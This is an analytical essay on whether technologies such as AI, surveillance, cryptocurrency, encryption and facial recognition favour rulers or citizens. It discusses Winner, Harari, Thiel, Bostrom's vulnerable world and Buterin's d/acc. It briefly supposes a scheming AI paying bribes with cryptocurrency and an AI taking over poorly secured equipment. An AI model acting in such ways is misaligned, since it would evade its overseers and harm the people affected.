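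Winner considers the atomic bomb political by its nature because it is so dangerous that its owners, whether democrats or dictators, must keep it under a strict chain of command. Friedrich Engels had made a similar argument about industry in 1872. He told anarchists that cotton mills and railways would still need someone in authority after a revolution, because the steam engine would still set the timing of the work. Advocates of solar power make the weaker claim that it suits a democratic society because local communities can run it themselves. They don't say that it requires democracy.

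It also matters whether a technology affects only the people who operate it or society as a whole. Officers who handle nuclear weapons have to obey orders, but the United States, Britain and France have had these weapons for decades and still hold elections. Winner thought democracies have to work to keep the habits of nuclear command from spreading. He worried more about plutonium as a reactor fuel, because the fear of theft could lead governments to use wiretaps and informers against nuclear workers and even ordinary citizens.

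The plutonium example creates a problem for Orwell's rule, because cheap weapons may favour citizens only if they are not too destructive. Orwell thought that a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have plunged the world into barbarism, but might also have ended the centralised police state. Winner's reasoning suggests that people could just as easily have demanded a much stronger police state, since almost anyone might have a bomb in the garage.

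Coal is a good test of the weaker claim that a technology is compatible with certain politics. 4TU.Ethics' *Does Energy Have Politics?* (2026) summarises the historian Timothy Mitchell's argument that coal helped bring about mass democracy in Europe and North America. Miners, railway workers and dockers could paralyse an economy by striking, and used this power to win voting rights, legal unions and the eight-hour day. In Britain, miners' strikes in 1972 and 1974 led to the fall of a Conservative government. By 1984 Margaret Thatcher's government had large stocks of coal and could also use oil and nuclear power, and it defeated the miners.

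But Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China also industrialised with coal, and none of them developed the kind of democracy that Mitchell describes. Coal seems to have given workers an opportunity that they could use only in some countries. Winner similarly predicted that the social effects of renewable energy would depend on the details of both the hardware and the institutions that supplied it, in a passage that 4TU.Ethics quotes from the 1980 version of his essay.

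### AI, cryptocurrency and central control

Peter Thiel applied this kind of reasoning to cryptocurrency and AI in a debate at Stanford University on 31 January 2018. According to Stanford News' *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics*, he said that "crypto is libertarian and AI is communist". People can send cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin to each other without a bank. CTOvision quotes a longer version in which he called crypto "decentralizing" and AI "centralizing". Thiel rejected parity from a libertarian starting point because he thought crypto helped individuals and AI helped governments.

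Thiel explained the idea more fully in the Manhattan Institute's *2019 Wriston Lecture*. When he was starting PayPal, he hoped that technology would free money from government control, and he thought bitcoin still had some of that potential. But AI, big data, centralised databases and surveillance did not seem libertarian to him at all. Thiel has a financial stake in both kinds of technology. He co-founded Palantir, which works for governments, and his venture capital firm reportedly put $100 million into bitcoin in 2023 (The Block, *Peter Thiel continues holding Bitcoin despite reservations*).

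Thiel's opponent at Stanford was Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. crypto.news' *Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman* reports that Hoffman agreed with him but offered another metaphor, calling cryptocurrencies "anarchy" and AI "the rule of law". Hoffman divides the two technologies as Thiel does but reverses his judgement of them. Decentralisation can leave nobody able to stop a fraud, while a central authority can at least enforce the rules. But the rule of law also requires rulers to obey the law, and nothing about AI makes them do so. Hoffman's comparison works only if courts or legislatures control the people who run the AI.

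In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), the historian Yuval Noah Harari explains why AI might favour central control. He describes democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing information. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate them in one place. In the twentieth century no central office could process everything fast enough, which he considers one reason the Soviet economy fell behind. AI can process far more, and it usually improves with more data. He expects a database with all the information on a billion people to produce much better algorithms than one with partial information on a million.

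This directly challenges Hayek's argument that no planner can gather the knowledge scattered through an economy. Hayek's followers can reply that a lot of this knowledge isn't in any database until people act on it. For example, a shopkeeper often finds out what customers will pay only by changing the price. People who know that the government is listening may also hide what they think, which makes its data worse. Countries without dictators can also build huge databases, as Google has shown.

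Harari compares how well countries perform, not how much power governments have over their people. A dictatorship could fall behind economically and still use AI to control its citizens more tightly. Harari later qualified his view in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, arguing that autocrats have usually had most to fear from their own subordinates and that one who gives AI too much power could come under its control. That may worry a dictator, but it would not make the dictator's subjects freer.

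In *The fragile equilibrium of technology, liberty and power* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2024), the former central banker Paul Tucker places these fears in a longer history. He argues that technology and liberalism strengthened each other for three centuries, largely because new technology made it easier for people to resist, by which he means making it less rewarding to rule over them. Firearms directly helped people resist. Trade produced a merchant class that could press for rights, and factories brought together workers who could demand the vote.

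He fears that surveillance has ended this partnership. Complete surveillance means combining information about everything that anyone does, and the state is best placed to do this because it already has a monopoly on force. Individuals can film everyone they deal with, as some cyclists do, but they still need a court to act on the footage.

Tucker's history is more cheerful than Orwell's, though it covers many of the same years. Orwell saw tanks and bombers making states stronger, while Tucker is thinking mostly of trade and industry. They could both be right, because factories may have given workers some of the power that modern armies took from them. But one terrible exception to Tucker's partnership was the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seed, which made American cotton much more profitable from the 1790s and so helped slavery to spread. Tucker says only that technology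 broadened resistance on the whole, which allows for such exceptions but makes it harder to predict the effect of the next invention.

### How a technology's leaning can change

Falling costs can change which side a technology favours. If the tracking system in the earlier example cost $100,000 to build, the small group would pay $21 per head and might well buy one. The state's cost per head would also fall, from $3 to just over $1, so it could afford several systems or a much better one. A lower price narrows the cost gap but doesn't guarantee that citizens gain power overall.

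People have also been bad at predicting which side a technology will help. Winner quotes the historian Daniel Boorstin, who praised television in the 1970s for its power "to disband armies, to cashier presidents". Orwell noted that people had expected radio to promote international understanding, but that it had insulated countries from each other instead. Turner argues in *Machine Politics* (2019) that today's authoritarians depend on forms of communication that people first imagined as a way to defeat them. These failures are a good reason to be wary of confident claims about which side a new technology will favour, though they don't prove that technologies favour neither side.

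Design can also change whom a technology favours. Winner cites the historian David Noble's work on two ways of automating machine tools. In one, a machinist makes a part by hand, and the machine records and repeats the movements. In the other, called numerical control, the machine follows a program that managers can have someone in an office prepare. The two systems use similar components, but the recording system leaves more control with the machinist. Winner thinks people have by far the most freedom to make such choices when a technology is new, because habits and investments later make it harder to change course.

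Thiel allows that a technology's political leaning can change. In a talk released as Mind Matters' *Peter Thiel at COSM* (2021), he suggested that "maybe the pendulum can swing back" towards decentralisation and privacy. In a 2020 Hoover Institution interview, he called the talk about AI "somewhat exaggerated" and said libertarians should think about individual agency, not large historic forces. Harari also thinks people can change the direction. In a passage quoted in Democracy Digest's *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, he urges readers to stop too much data from ending up in too few hands and to keep distributed data processing more efficient than centralised processing.

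Both halves of Thiel's pairing now look too simple. Bitcoin records every payment on a public ledger, which the police can read. The ledger shows addresses instead of names, but many exchanges that turn bitcoin into ordinary money must check customers' identities, so investigators can often connect a payment to a person. In 2021 the US Justice Department recovered most of the bitcoin that Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company, had paid to hackers. A government might find bitcoin easier to trace than banknotes. Other cryptocurrencies, such as Monero, hide the sender and the amount, so cryptocurrencies differ in how much they protect people from the state.

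AI is also less centralised than Thiel's slogan implies. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, but some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. These models trail the best closed ones, but their users don't have to pay for the training, so they are more like free encryption software than like the tracking system. Thiel's description fits surveillance much better, since the police still have most of the cameras and identity records.

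## The case that political institutions decide the outcome

Coal helped British miners win political rights, but Chinese miners never gained anything similar from it. Some writers conclude from cases like this that whether a technology inherently favours rulers or citizens matters much less than the laws, organisations and rival centres of power around it. On this view, asking whether facial recognition favours rulers is largely a mistake, because the answer depends on who can stop the police from misusing it. Its supporters can accept that a technology can serve both oppression and freedom without accepting that it serves both equally, since the same technology could help rulers a lot in one country and citizens a lot in another. They can also expect wide access to a technology to protect freedom in some countries but not in others.

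### Diamond and Morozov on the internet

*Liberation Technology* (Diamond, 2010) gives an optimistic version of this view. Diamond, a political scientist at Stanford University, uses the term for any information and communication technology that can expand political, social and economic freedom. He doesn't think it necessarily will, and calls technology "merely a tool, open to both noble and nefarious purposes".

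One of his cases shows both purposes. In March 2003 police in Guangzhou detained 27-year-old Sun Zhigang for lacking the right papers, and he died after a beating in custody. A liberal newspaper exposed the killing, websites across China republished the story, and by June the government had announced it would close more than 800 detention centres for migrants. Local officials then jailed one of the paper's editors, and the authorities shut down a website his lawyer had set up. The internet had helped citizens change national policy, but it didn't protect them from the authorities.

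Diamond was more hopeful about Malaysia. The government dominated print and broadcasting but left the internet relatively free, and in 1999 two journalists used about $9,000 of their own money to start an online newspaper, Malaysiakini. In 2008 the ruling coalition had its worst election in half a century. Diamond thought the online press had helped, but he expected any transition to democracy to come mainly from political causes, such as a united opposition and the regime's own blunders. His forecast held up quite well. The coalition lost power in 2018, after a huge corruption scandal and a former prime minister's move to the opposition.

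Evgeny Morozov, a writer from Belarus who had spent about three years training bloggers and activists in the former Soviet Union, was much more sceptical. In *The Net Delusion* (2011), a talk about his book of the same name, he describes how Iranian state news agencies reposted the thousands of photographs that protesters had put online in 2009, circled unidentified faces in red, and asked readers to name the people.

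Morozov also disputes the "dictator's dilemma", the idea that a dictator must either censor the internet and damage the economy or open it and risk losing control. He thinks governments can escape it by censoring some people more than others. An investment banker could read anything, while someone whose online friends were all human rights activists could see only a few approved sites.

Morozov's East German example is a problem for the view that institutions decide the outcome. About 80 percent of the country's territory could receive Western television, and he says that people who couldn't get it were more likely to protest and to apply to leave. The most popular programmes were American soap operas, which may have worked a bit like Mumford's "magnificent bribe". People with and without Western television lived under the same government and laws, so if television caused the difference,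 the technology had an effect of its own. Viewers in a freer country might still have reacted differently.

Morozov attacks "Internet-centrism", the belief that the internet has a logic that will reshape every society it reaches, but his critics think he is inconsistent. Internet Governance Project's *What Is Evgeny Morozov Trying to Prove* (2011) agrees with the attack but accuses him of the same mistake when he blames the internet for gang wars and the trade in endangered species. According to Times Higher Education's review of *The Net Delusion*, he repeatedly argues that the internet may be a natural tool for dictators, which would put him closer to Orwell than to Diamond.

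### Who steers innovation

Diamond and Morozov mostly take the internet as it is and ask who uses it better. Institutions also affect which technologies people develop, as the economists Acemoglu and Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023). They mainly challenge the "productivity bandwagon", the assumption that better technology makes firms want more workers and so raises wages. Markus' Academy's summary of a lecture by Acemoglu, also titled *Power and Progress*, explains that shared prosperity requires both technology that makes workers more productive and institutions that give them part of the gain.

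To see why the bandwagon can fail, suppose 100 workers in a mill make 1,000 metres of cloth a day. A new machine lets 20 workers make the same amount, so output per worker rises from 10 metres to 50. But if a twenty-first worker would have nothing to do, the owner has no reason to hire one, and 80 people need new jobs. A different machine might let each additional worker make 15 metres a day instead of 10. The owner would then want to hire more people and might have to pay them more. An owner who is fighting a union, as McCormick was, may prefer the first machine even if the second would be better for everyone else.

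Medieval mills are one of the book's examples of progress that did not bring shared prosperity. In 1191 a dean called Herbert built a windmill near Bury St Edmunds and argued that nobody should be denied the use of the wind. The local abbot, whose own mills stood to lose business, threatened to have it pulled down, and Herbert dismantled it. The abbot's power restricted a technology that might look decentralising because wind is free. Industrial machinery was also slow to benefit workers, whose incomes stagnated during England's first hundred years of industrialisation, according to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative. Acemoglu and Johnson think workers benefited once unions and the vote gave them enough power to force owners to share the gains.

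The same reasoning could apply to control. If the police are the best customers for face-matching software, companies will develop what the police want, and research on Chinese police contracts suggests this happens. Acemoglu argues in a lecture essay that AI is already weakening democracy through surveillance and misinformation.

But most of the book's argument is about income, and people's incomes can rise without their becoming freer. Chinese factory wages rose enormously from the 1990s, largely because employers had to compete for workers, even though those workers had no independent unions or competitive elections and gained little power over the state.

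### The same software under different rules

Clearview AI, an American company, sells software that compares a face with billions of photographs copied from the web. Clearview supplies both the software and the photographs, so two police forces that buy it get nearly the same tool. Differences in what they can do with it come mostly from the rules each force must follow.

A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their biometric data, such as face measurements, and lets people sue companies that don't. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under this law. In a 2022 settlement, the company agreed to stop selling its database to most private firms nationwide and, for five years, to police in Illinois. Neighbouring Indiana had no such law, so its police can buy a search tool that Illinois police cannot. The Indiana State Police were among Clearview's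 first customers.

The settlement may not have changed much in Chicago at first. The Bulwark's *How Authoritarians Will Use AI* (2024) reports that the city's police, like those in Los Angeles and many Canadian cities, had already refused to use Clearview by 2020. Peter Sloly, a former Ottawa police chief, said in an interview for the book *The AI Dilemma* that chiefs had "held themselves in check". But a chief can reverse that decision unless the law bans the tool. Self-restraint also failed elsewhere in Canada. The federal privacy commissioner found in 2021 that the national police had broken the law by using Clearview.

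Even a legal ban may not stop police from using facial recognition. San Francisco barred its police from using it in 2019, but The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers there had asked other forces to run searches for them. Detroit restricted the technology instead of banning it. After its police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 because of a false match, a settlement barred them from arresting anyone based on a match alone. This protects people from some wrongful arrests, but it would not protect a protester whom the software identified correctly.

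Moscow's police had similar technology and far weaker limits on its use. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-sized cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police apparently used facial recognition to find him, and a court fined him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, but Russia had left the Council of Europe the year before and ignored the judgment, which Glukhin had no way to enforce.

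These cases strongly suggest that rules affect how police use facial recognition. The cases are weaker evidence about who gains power overall, because police in places that restrict the technology may have been less likely to abuse it anyway.

### Hammond on rules made for older costs

Technology can also change the effect of a rule that stays the same. In the 1970s the US Supreme Court held that the government needs no warrant for information people willingly give to a company. At the time this covered records such as bank records and lists of dialled numbers. Companies now also hold browsing histories and years of purchases. The court made an exception for phone location records in 2018, but the older rule still covers a great deal.

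The economist Samuel Hammond thinks AI will do this to institutions in general. In his essay series *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), he asks readers to imagine cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. Every house would then give its owner less privacy, even if nobody broke a lock. People could get used to having no privacy, line their homes with lead, or ban the glasses and create an authority to inspect everyone's eyewear. This seriously challenges the access claim, because giving everyone a powerful tool could make people demand a much more intrusive state.

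Hammond does think institutions matter. He borrows the "narrow corridor" from Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, who hold that liberty needs a balance between state and society. A state that is too strong becomes despotic, and one that is too weak can't protect anyone. Hammond adds that the balance depends on transaction costs, meaning the trouble and expense of finding people, bargaining with them and checking what they do. The second essay in the Foundation for American Innovation series calls liberal democracy "the byproduct of a contingent technological equilibrium". If AI changes those costs quickly, laws that once kept a country in the corridor may no longer do so.

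A country could leave the corridor on either side. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn of a "despotic Leviathan" with far better surveillance and an "absent Leviathan" that loses its legitimacy to private groups with powerful AI. In his 2023 essays, Hammond mostly predicts the second for liberal democracies. Constitutions restrain governments more than companies, and companies adopt AI faster, so he expects more of life to move into privately run spaces where, as in airports, people give up rights to get in.

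His example of a small regime change is the arrival of Uber and Lyft. According to the third essay in the Foundation for American Innovation series, taxis' share of trips in markets like New York fell from about 90 percent to 10 percent in five years, and control passed from a public commission to private platforms. But the city's institutions did adapt, although late. In 2018 New York capped the number of ride-hailing cars, and the commission set minimum pay for their drivers.

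### How much time institutions have

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that institutions will usually have time to catch up. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to change how they work, and they expect the last step to take decades even if AI itself improves quickly. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned the buildings and jobs around it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. People use it far more now.

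They count mass surveillance and concentrated power among the most important risks of AI, because people and organisations will use it to pursue their own interests. They also oppose most attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, such as licences for developers or bans on open-weight models, since these would concentrate power further. Their position is close to the access claim, but unlike many libertarians they want governments to regulate high-risk uses and strengthen the free press.

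The weak point is that many of the brakes on adoption they describe are themselves institutions. One of their examples is a hospital tool for detecting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases. Hospitals worry about such errors because regulators and patients can hold them responsible. A police force that nobody can sue can tolerate many false matches. Delhi's police were scanning protesters in July 2026, months before the Supreme Court took up a challenge to the practice. Slow adoption may therefore give more time to countries that already have strong institutions than to those that need it.

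In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and that the US government is bad at the ordinary policymaking their approach requires. They therefore disagree with Hammond partly about whether governments can improve in time. They point out that American courts and officials eventually undid the government's encryption restrictions, which May had expected to fail whatever governments did.

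### How the view could fail

Institutions are partly products of earlier technology, which makes it hard to treat them as a separate cause. Hammond cites the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who studied the US federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905. Railways and the telegraph reached different places at different times, and the bureaucracy grew as politicians became able to monitor distant officials. AI could also change who makes decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI can change where control is best located by recording local knowledge and processing much more information, and that this weakens Hayek's case against central planning.

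The view can also easily become true by definition. For example, a defender can call a country's institutions good if an online newspaper helps the opposition there, and bad if the police close it. The Internet Governance Project makes a similar complaint about Morozov's claim that freedom needs the state, because he defines the state as whatever produces order. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological".

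To avoid this, researchers would have to measure institutions before a technology arrives. They could score the independence of courts, the freedom of the press and similar checks from 0 to 1, and then see how the technology changed rulers' power:

change in rulers' power = a + b × earlier strength of institutions

Here *a* is the effect where there are no checks, and *b* is how much the effect changes as checks get stronger. If *a* is 10 and *b* is −3, rulers gain 10 points in the least free country and 7 in the freest, so the technology favours rulers everywhere. If *b* is −20, rulers gain 10 points in the least free country but lose 10 in the freest, so institutions decide who benefits. For facial recognition, the institutional view predicts that protest will fall after police adopt it in countries with weak courts, but not in countries with strong ones. A similar fall in both would be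 strong evidence against that view. Hammond's theory also predicts that the scores will change after the technology arrives, so researchers would need to measure them again.

The argument passes a small version of this test in Illinois. The state's biometric law was nine years old when Clearview launched in 2017, so someone could have predicted then that the company would have more trouble there than in Indiana. But that prediction concerns sales, and a full test would have to compare political outcomes in the two states, for example turnout at protests. Researchers have had better opportunities for such comparisons with mobile phones and internet access, because these reached otherwise similar places at different times.

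## The case for choosing which technologies come first

Laws and courts often take years to catch up with a new technology, which can do a lot of harm in the meantime. Supporters of differential technology development would rather have protective technologies in place before dangerous ones arrive than wait for each invention and then argue about how to regulate it.

### Why the order matters

Nick Bostrom proposed this principle in 2002 and returned to it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He points out that it can work even if people will sooner or later develop every technology they can, because the order still affects how long they face a danger without protection. Suppose that terrorists will be able to make a new virus from 2035, but a vaccine against it will arrive only in 2040. If the chance of an attack is 10 percent a year, the chance of at least one attack in the five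 unprotected years is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent

If researchers delay the virus by two years and finish the vaccine two years early, people are unprotected for only one year and the risk falls to 10 percent.

Bostrom advises against research on laser isotope separation, which could let people enrich uranium in smaller facilities, and recommends better monitoring of disease outbreaks. He admits that choosing well is difficult and requires some idea of which discoveries will be dangerous.

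His principle aims at safety, which can conflict with freedom. For example, he wants to speed up technologies for detecting secret weapons programmes, but a government could use some of them to watch its own citizens. Anyone worried about domination also needs to know who will control the protective technologies.

### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin tries to solve this problem in *My techno-optimism* (2023), published a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but doubts that the pursuit of profit will produce the right technologies. In his term d/acc, "acc" means acceleration and "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential.

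Buterin thinks these ideas belong together because people who can easily defend themselves don't need a powerful protector. He credits Switzerland's mountains with helping it survive as a country where the cantons hold much of the power. Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia, sheltered people who lived without a state, while the open Eurasian steppes had no such protection. These examples give his argument some support, but they are selective. Afghanistan's mountains have also helped its people resist foreign armies, without producing anything like Swiss government.

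In a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin explains what goes wrong if people drop part of the programme. If they decentralise technology but neglect defence, everyone remains open to attack until somebody takes power by promising protection. If they build defences but let a central authority run them, that authority may become the main danger. And if they try to stop progress altogether, they lose its benefits while anyone who cheats gets ahead.

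| Area | Technologies Buterin would speed up |
|---|---|
| Physical infrastructure | Satellite internet; tools for living without long supply chains |
| Biology | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, wastewater testing, open-source vaccines |
| Computer security | Secure chips, hardened operating systems, zero-knowledge proofs |
| Information | Prediction markets; Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X |

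A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a fact without revealing anything else. For example, a voter with a digital passport could prove that she is a citizen who has not voted yet without revealing her identity. Community Notes gives priority to corrections that users from different political camps approve, so no central office has to decide what is true.

Biology is probably Buterin's best case. An air filter protects everyone in a room without identifying who is ill, and it is hard to turn into a weapon. Suppose each person with a new virus would normally infect three others. If filters halve that number, and voluntary precautions cut the remainder by 40 percent, each person infects 0.9 others on average and the outbreak shrinks. With either measure alone, it would keep growing. The filters therefore give governments less reason to order lockdowns or track people's contacts.

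Other technologies are harder to classify. Wastewater testing can detect a virus, but it can also show the police which buildings have drug users. Buterin acknowledges that some technologies fall on both sides, and answers that people also disagree about what counts as freedom but haven't given up on the idea of freedom.

He also has some evidence that people dislike central control of AI. He ran online polls asking whether people would rather have one group monopolise highly advanced AI or have everyone wait ten years for it. A majority preferred the delay in all nine cases, and by at least two to one in seven. The polls were small and people chose whether to answer, so they are weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

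### When defences take too long

AI safety researchers objected that good defences could take decades, while dangerous AI might be only a few years away. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism of his first essay, and in the second he considers ways to slow AI down.

His first choice is legal liability for damage. He would put much of it on users, partly because companies liable for their customers' actions might start spying on those customers. He also suggests holding people liable if an AI takes over their poorly secured equipment and causes a catastrophe, which would give everyone a reason to improve their security.

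If liability isn't enough, Buterin would build the capacity to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, signed an approval every week. Each approval would cover every chip or none, so a government could not exempt its own army. Consumer laptops would not need approval. In December 2025 he argued again that such a pause button would be more useful than a ban on new data centres.

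This is a big concession from an advocate of decentralisation, because any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI. But the power to stop everyone is much less useful to a would-be dictator than the power to choose who stops. Buterin agrees with libertarians that ordinary safety laws would exempt the military by default, and he designed the scheme to prevent that. He considers the scheme only temporary, because he expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

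### Tools that enforce boundaries

Rudolf Laine's essay *The technology of liberalism* applies the idea of choosing which technologies come first more directly to freedom. Some technologies, such as engines and more capable AI models, give people more power to reshape the world. Others, such as locks and encryption, help people keep control of their own affairs. Laine fears that AI will advance the first kind much faster than the second, and he wants technologists to correct the imbalance.

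A good boundary often has to be selective. A front door is useful because it lets in people with a key and keeps everyone else out. Laine particularly admires Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two strangers agree on a secret even if someone hears everything they send each other.

In a small example, Ana and Ben publicly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. Ana secretly chooses 3, works out 5³ = 125, divides by 23 and sends Ben the remainder, 10. Ben secretly chooses 7, works out 5⁷ = 78,125, divides by 23 and sends Ana the remainder, 17. Ana then raises 17 to the power 3, Ben raises 10 to the power 7, and both get a remainder of 14 when they divide by 23. They can use 14 as a key, although neither ever sent it. An eavesdropper could crack this example by trying every possible secret, but with numbers hundreds of digits long, that would take any ordinary computer far too much time. A large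 quantum computer could break this method, so people will need to replace it in time.

Tanks and bombers, Orwell's examples, favour rich states because they are expensive. Encryption does the opposite, because a citizen can encrypt a message for almost nothing and even a rich state may be unable to read it. Laine also recommends solar panels with home batteries, open-source software, and ways to run AI on rented computers without the computers' owner being able to read the data. He has a commercial interest here, since his company, Workshop Labs, is trying to build more decentralised AI.

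Laine acknowledges the limits of liberalism, by which he means giving everyone a sphere that others may not invade. People disagree about where the boundaries are, and most want outsiders to intervene in some cases, such as genocide. A freedom that is harmless today may also become dangerous. For example, cryptocurrency can help people in unstable countries, but a scheming AI could use it to pay bribes. Free competition may let some people gain enough power to override everyone else's boundaries. Liberalism also leaves people to work out for themselves what is worth doing with their freedom.

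The most important limit on the access claim is that somebody has to enforce the boundaries. Encryption can keep a diary private, but it can't stop a burglar from taking the laptop, so people still need police and courts. Laine points out that anyone who wants power will then try to take control of these institutions.

### Objections to Laine's essay

Encryption can't protect everyone the police want to arrest, but it makes it much harder for them to find out whom to arrest. One reader objected that someone stronger can simply beat the password out of its owner, and that to avoid this, people would have to hide the fact that they have a secret, which is extremely difficult. The objection is right about a dissident whom the police have already identified, but coercion takes a lot of work on a large scale. If an officer needs one day to force a password out of someone, reading a million people's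 messages this way takes a million days of work, while software could search unencrypted messages in hours.

The same reader pointed out that defensive tools can protect wrongdoers, giving the example of a future in which someone tortures simulated minds inside an encrypted computer. In more familiar cases, a secret police force can encrypt its records of torture, and a dictator with good missile defences has less to fear from other countries or from rebels. Defensive technology can therefore favour rulers. This is a serious problem for d/acc's claim that easy defence helps democracy, because it does so only if ordinary people get the defences too.

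Another reader doubted that anyone could have steered AI. Laine's main evidence for steering is solar power, which became cheaper as manufacturers made more panels. Buterin also cites solar panels, attributing their progress to decades of deliberate work and funding. The reader replied that AI improved mainly because developers used more computing power and data, and that researchers had wrongly expected powerful AI to run on the small computers available to universities. If so, anyone who had insisted on small, decentralised AI would have ended up with a much weaker technology.

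*All Watched Over* (2026) accepts that more computing power produces more intelligence but denies that this settles who will control that intelligence. People and legislators can still decide how to trade efficiency and safety against individual autonomy. This seems right, but it shifts the choice from which technologies people invent to how they govern them, which is closer to the institutional view.

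The same is true of the work of the Cosmos Institute, which trains technologists in philosophy. Laine opens his essay with a line from its founder, Brendan McCord, who wrote in CNAS's *How Can We Develop AI That Helps, Rather Than Harms, People?* (2025) that people must "build for freedom or watch as others build for control". In another paper, *AI: Standing at the Crossroads*, McCord rejects both central global control of AI and the belief that markets and innovation are ends in themselves. But his example in the talk *A $1 Trillion AI revolution Is Coming* (2025) is the printing press, which Benjamin Franklin used to put knowledge beyond the reach of authority and which others later used very differently. Inventing the press before or after other technologies would not have determined which use prevailed.

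Harry Law gives a better example of choice in Cosmos Institute's *Autonomy or Empire*. Russia's nineteenth-century railways spread out from St Petersburg and Moscow along routes the state chose for moving troops and controlling the provinces. American railways mostly stretched westward and were built with private money and public support. This design gave the central government less control, but the railway companies became powerful enough to set freight rates and decide the fortunes of whole regions, and many farmers came to depend on them.

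### Bostrom's case against wide access

The access claim is hardest to defend for a technology that makes mass destruction easy. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

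Atomic bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and only nine states have them. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in the 1930s that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. A government could have closed physics departments, but the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. After the first cities burned, governments might have banned glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people on the spot. Bostrom considers this the optimistic scenario, because in his pessimistic one factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

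A simple calculation shows why wide access would be so dangerous:

expected attackers = people with access × share willing to attack

If 8 billion people have access to a technology that can destroy a city, and one in a million would use it that way whatever the punishment, there are 8,000 attackers. If only 10,000 people have access, the expected number of attackers is 0.01. With universal access, the attacks would happen even though almost everyone is peaceful, and even if the police caught every attacker afterwards. Making people kinder wouldn't help much, because halving the number of willing attackers would still leave 4,000.

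Bostrom's general claim, the vulnerable world hypothesis, is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

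Cheap weapons are only one way technology could cause a catastrophe. States might gain so much from striking first that they start a devastating war. Billions of people might each do a little damage that adds up to disaster, as in a much worse version of global warming. An experiment might go wrong in a way nobody foresaw. Restricting citizens' access to dangerous technology would do little to prevent a war between states, and Bostrom thinks stronger domestic surveillance could even make one more likely.

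He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" meant to stop individuals with cheap weapons. Everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI would interpret the recordings as they arrived, and officers would investigate anything suspicious. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. Governments might need to build the system before anyone discovered the weapon, since a blogger could publish the method for making it within days of a scientific paper. For some threats, he suggests milder measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs a DNA synthesis machine.

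Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true or give an overall verdict on whether governments should build such a system. He grants that the system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative.

### Defences or surveillance

Buterin would instead build defences that make the surveillance unnecessary. *d/acc* cites Bostrom's neck tags as an example of extreme central control and warns that central authorities are often the source of the risk. He says that government-funded research may have caused the Covid pandemic and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Laine adds that poor defences against pandemics may one day give someone an excuse to centralise power.

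Defensive technology is a good answer to many pathogens, because filters and vaccines can protect people whoever releases the virus. It would not work against nuclear bombs that were easy to make, because no comparable defence can protect a city from one. Bostrom also wants better defences, but he notes that they may be much harder to develop than the weapons, or may never catch up. Whether d/acc is enough therefore depends on facts about physics and biology that nobody can choose.

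Libertarians can reply that a state able to watch everyone all the time would itself be the catastrophe. Hitler, Stalin and Mao had much weaker tools, and constant surveillance could make a tyranny permanent by exposing every plot against it. It could also make more people angry enough to attack. But a libertarian who accepts Bostrom's scenario has to compare two terrible outcomes. Surveillance that always prevented devastation would be the lesser evil if:

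chance of devastation × harm of devastation > chance of tyranny × harm of tyranny

If surveillance adds a 20 percent chance of tyranny, and the tyranny would be half as bad as the devastation, surveillance is worthwhile only when the chance of devastation without it is above 10 percent. Nobody knows these numbers, and a permanent tyranny could be worse than a disaster from which people eventually recover.

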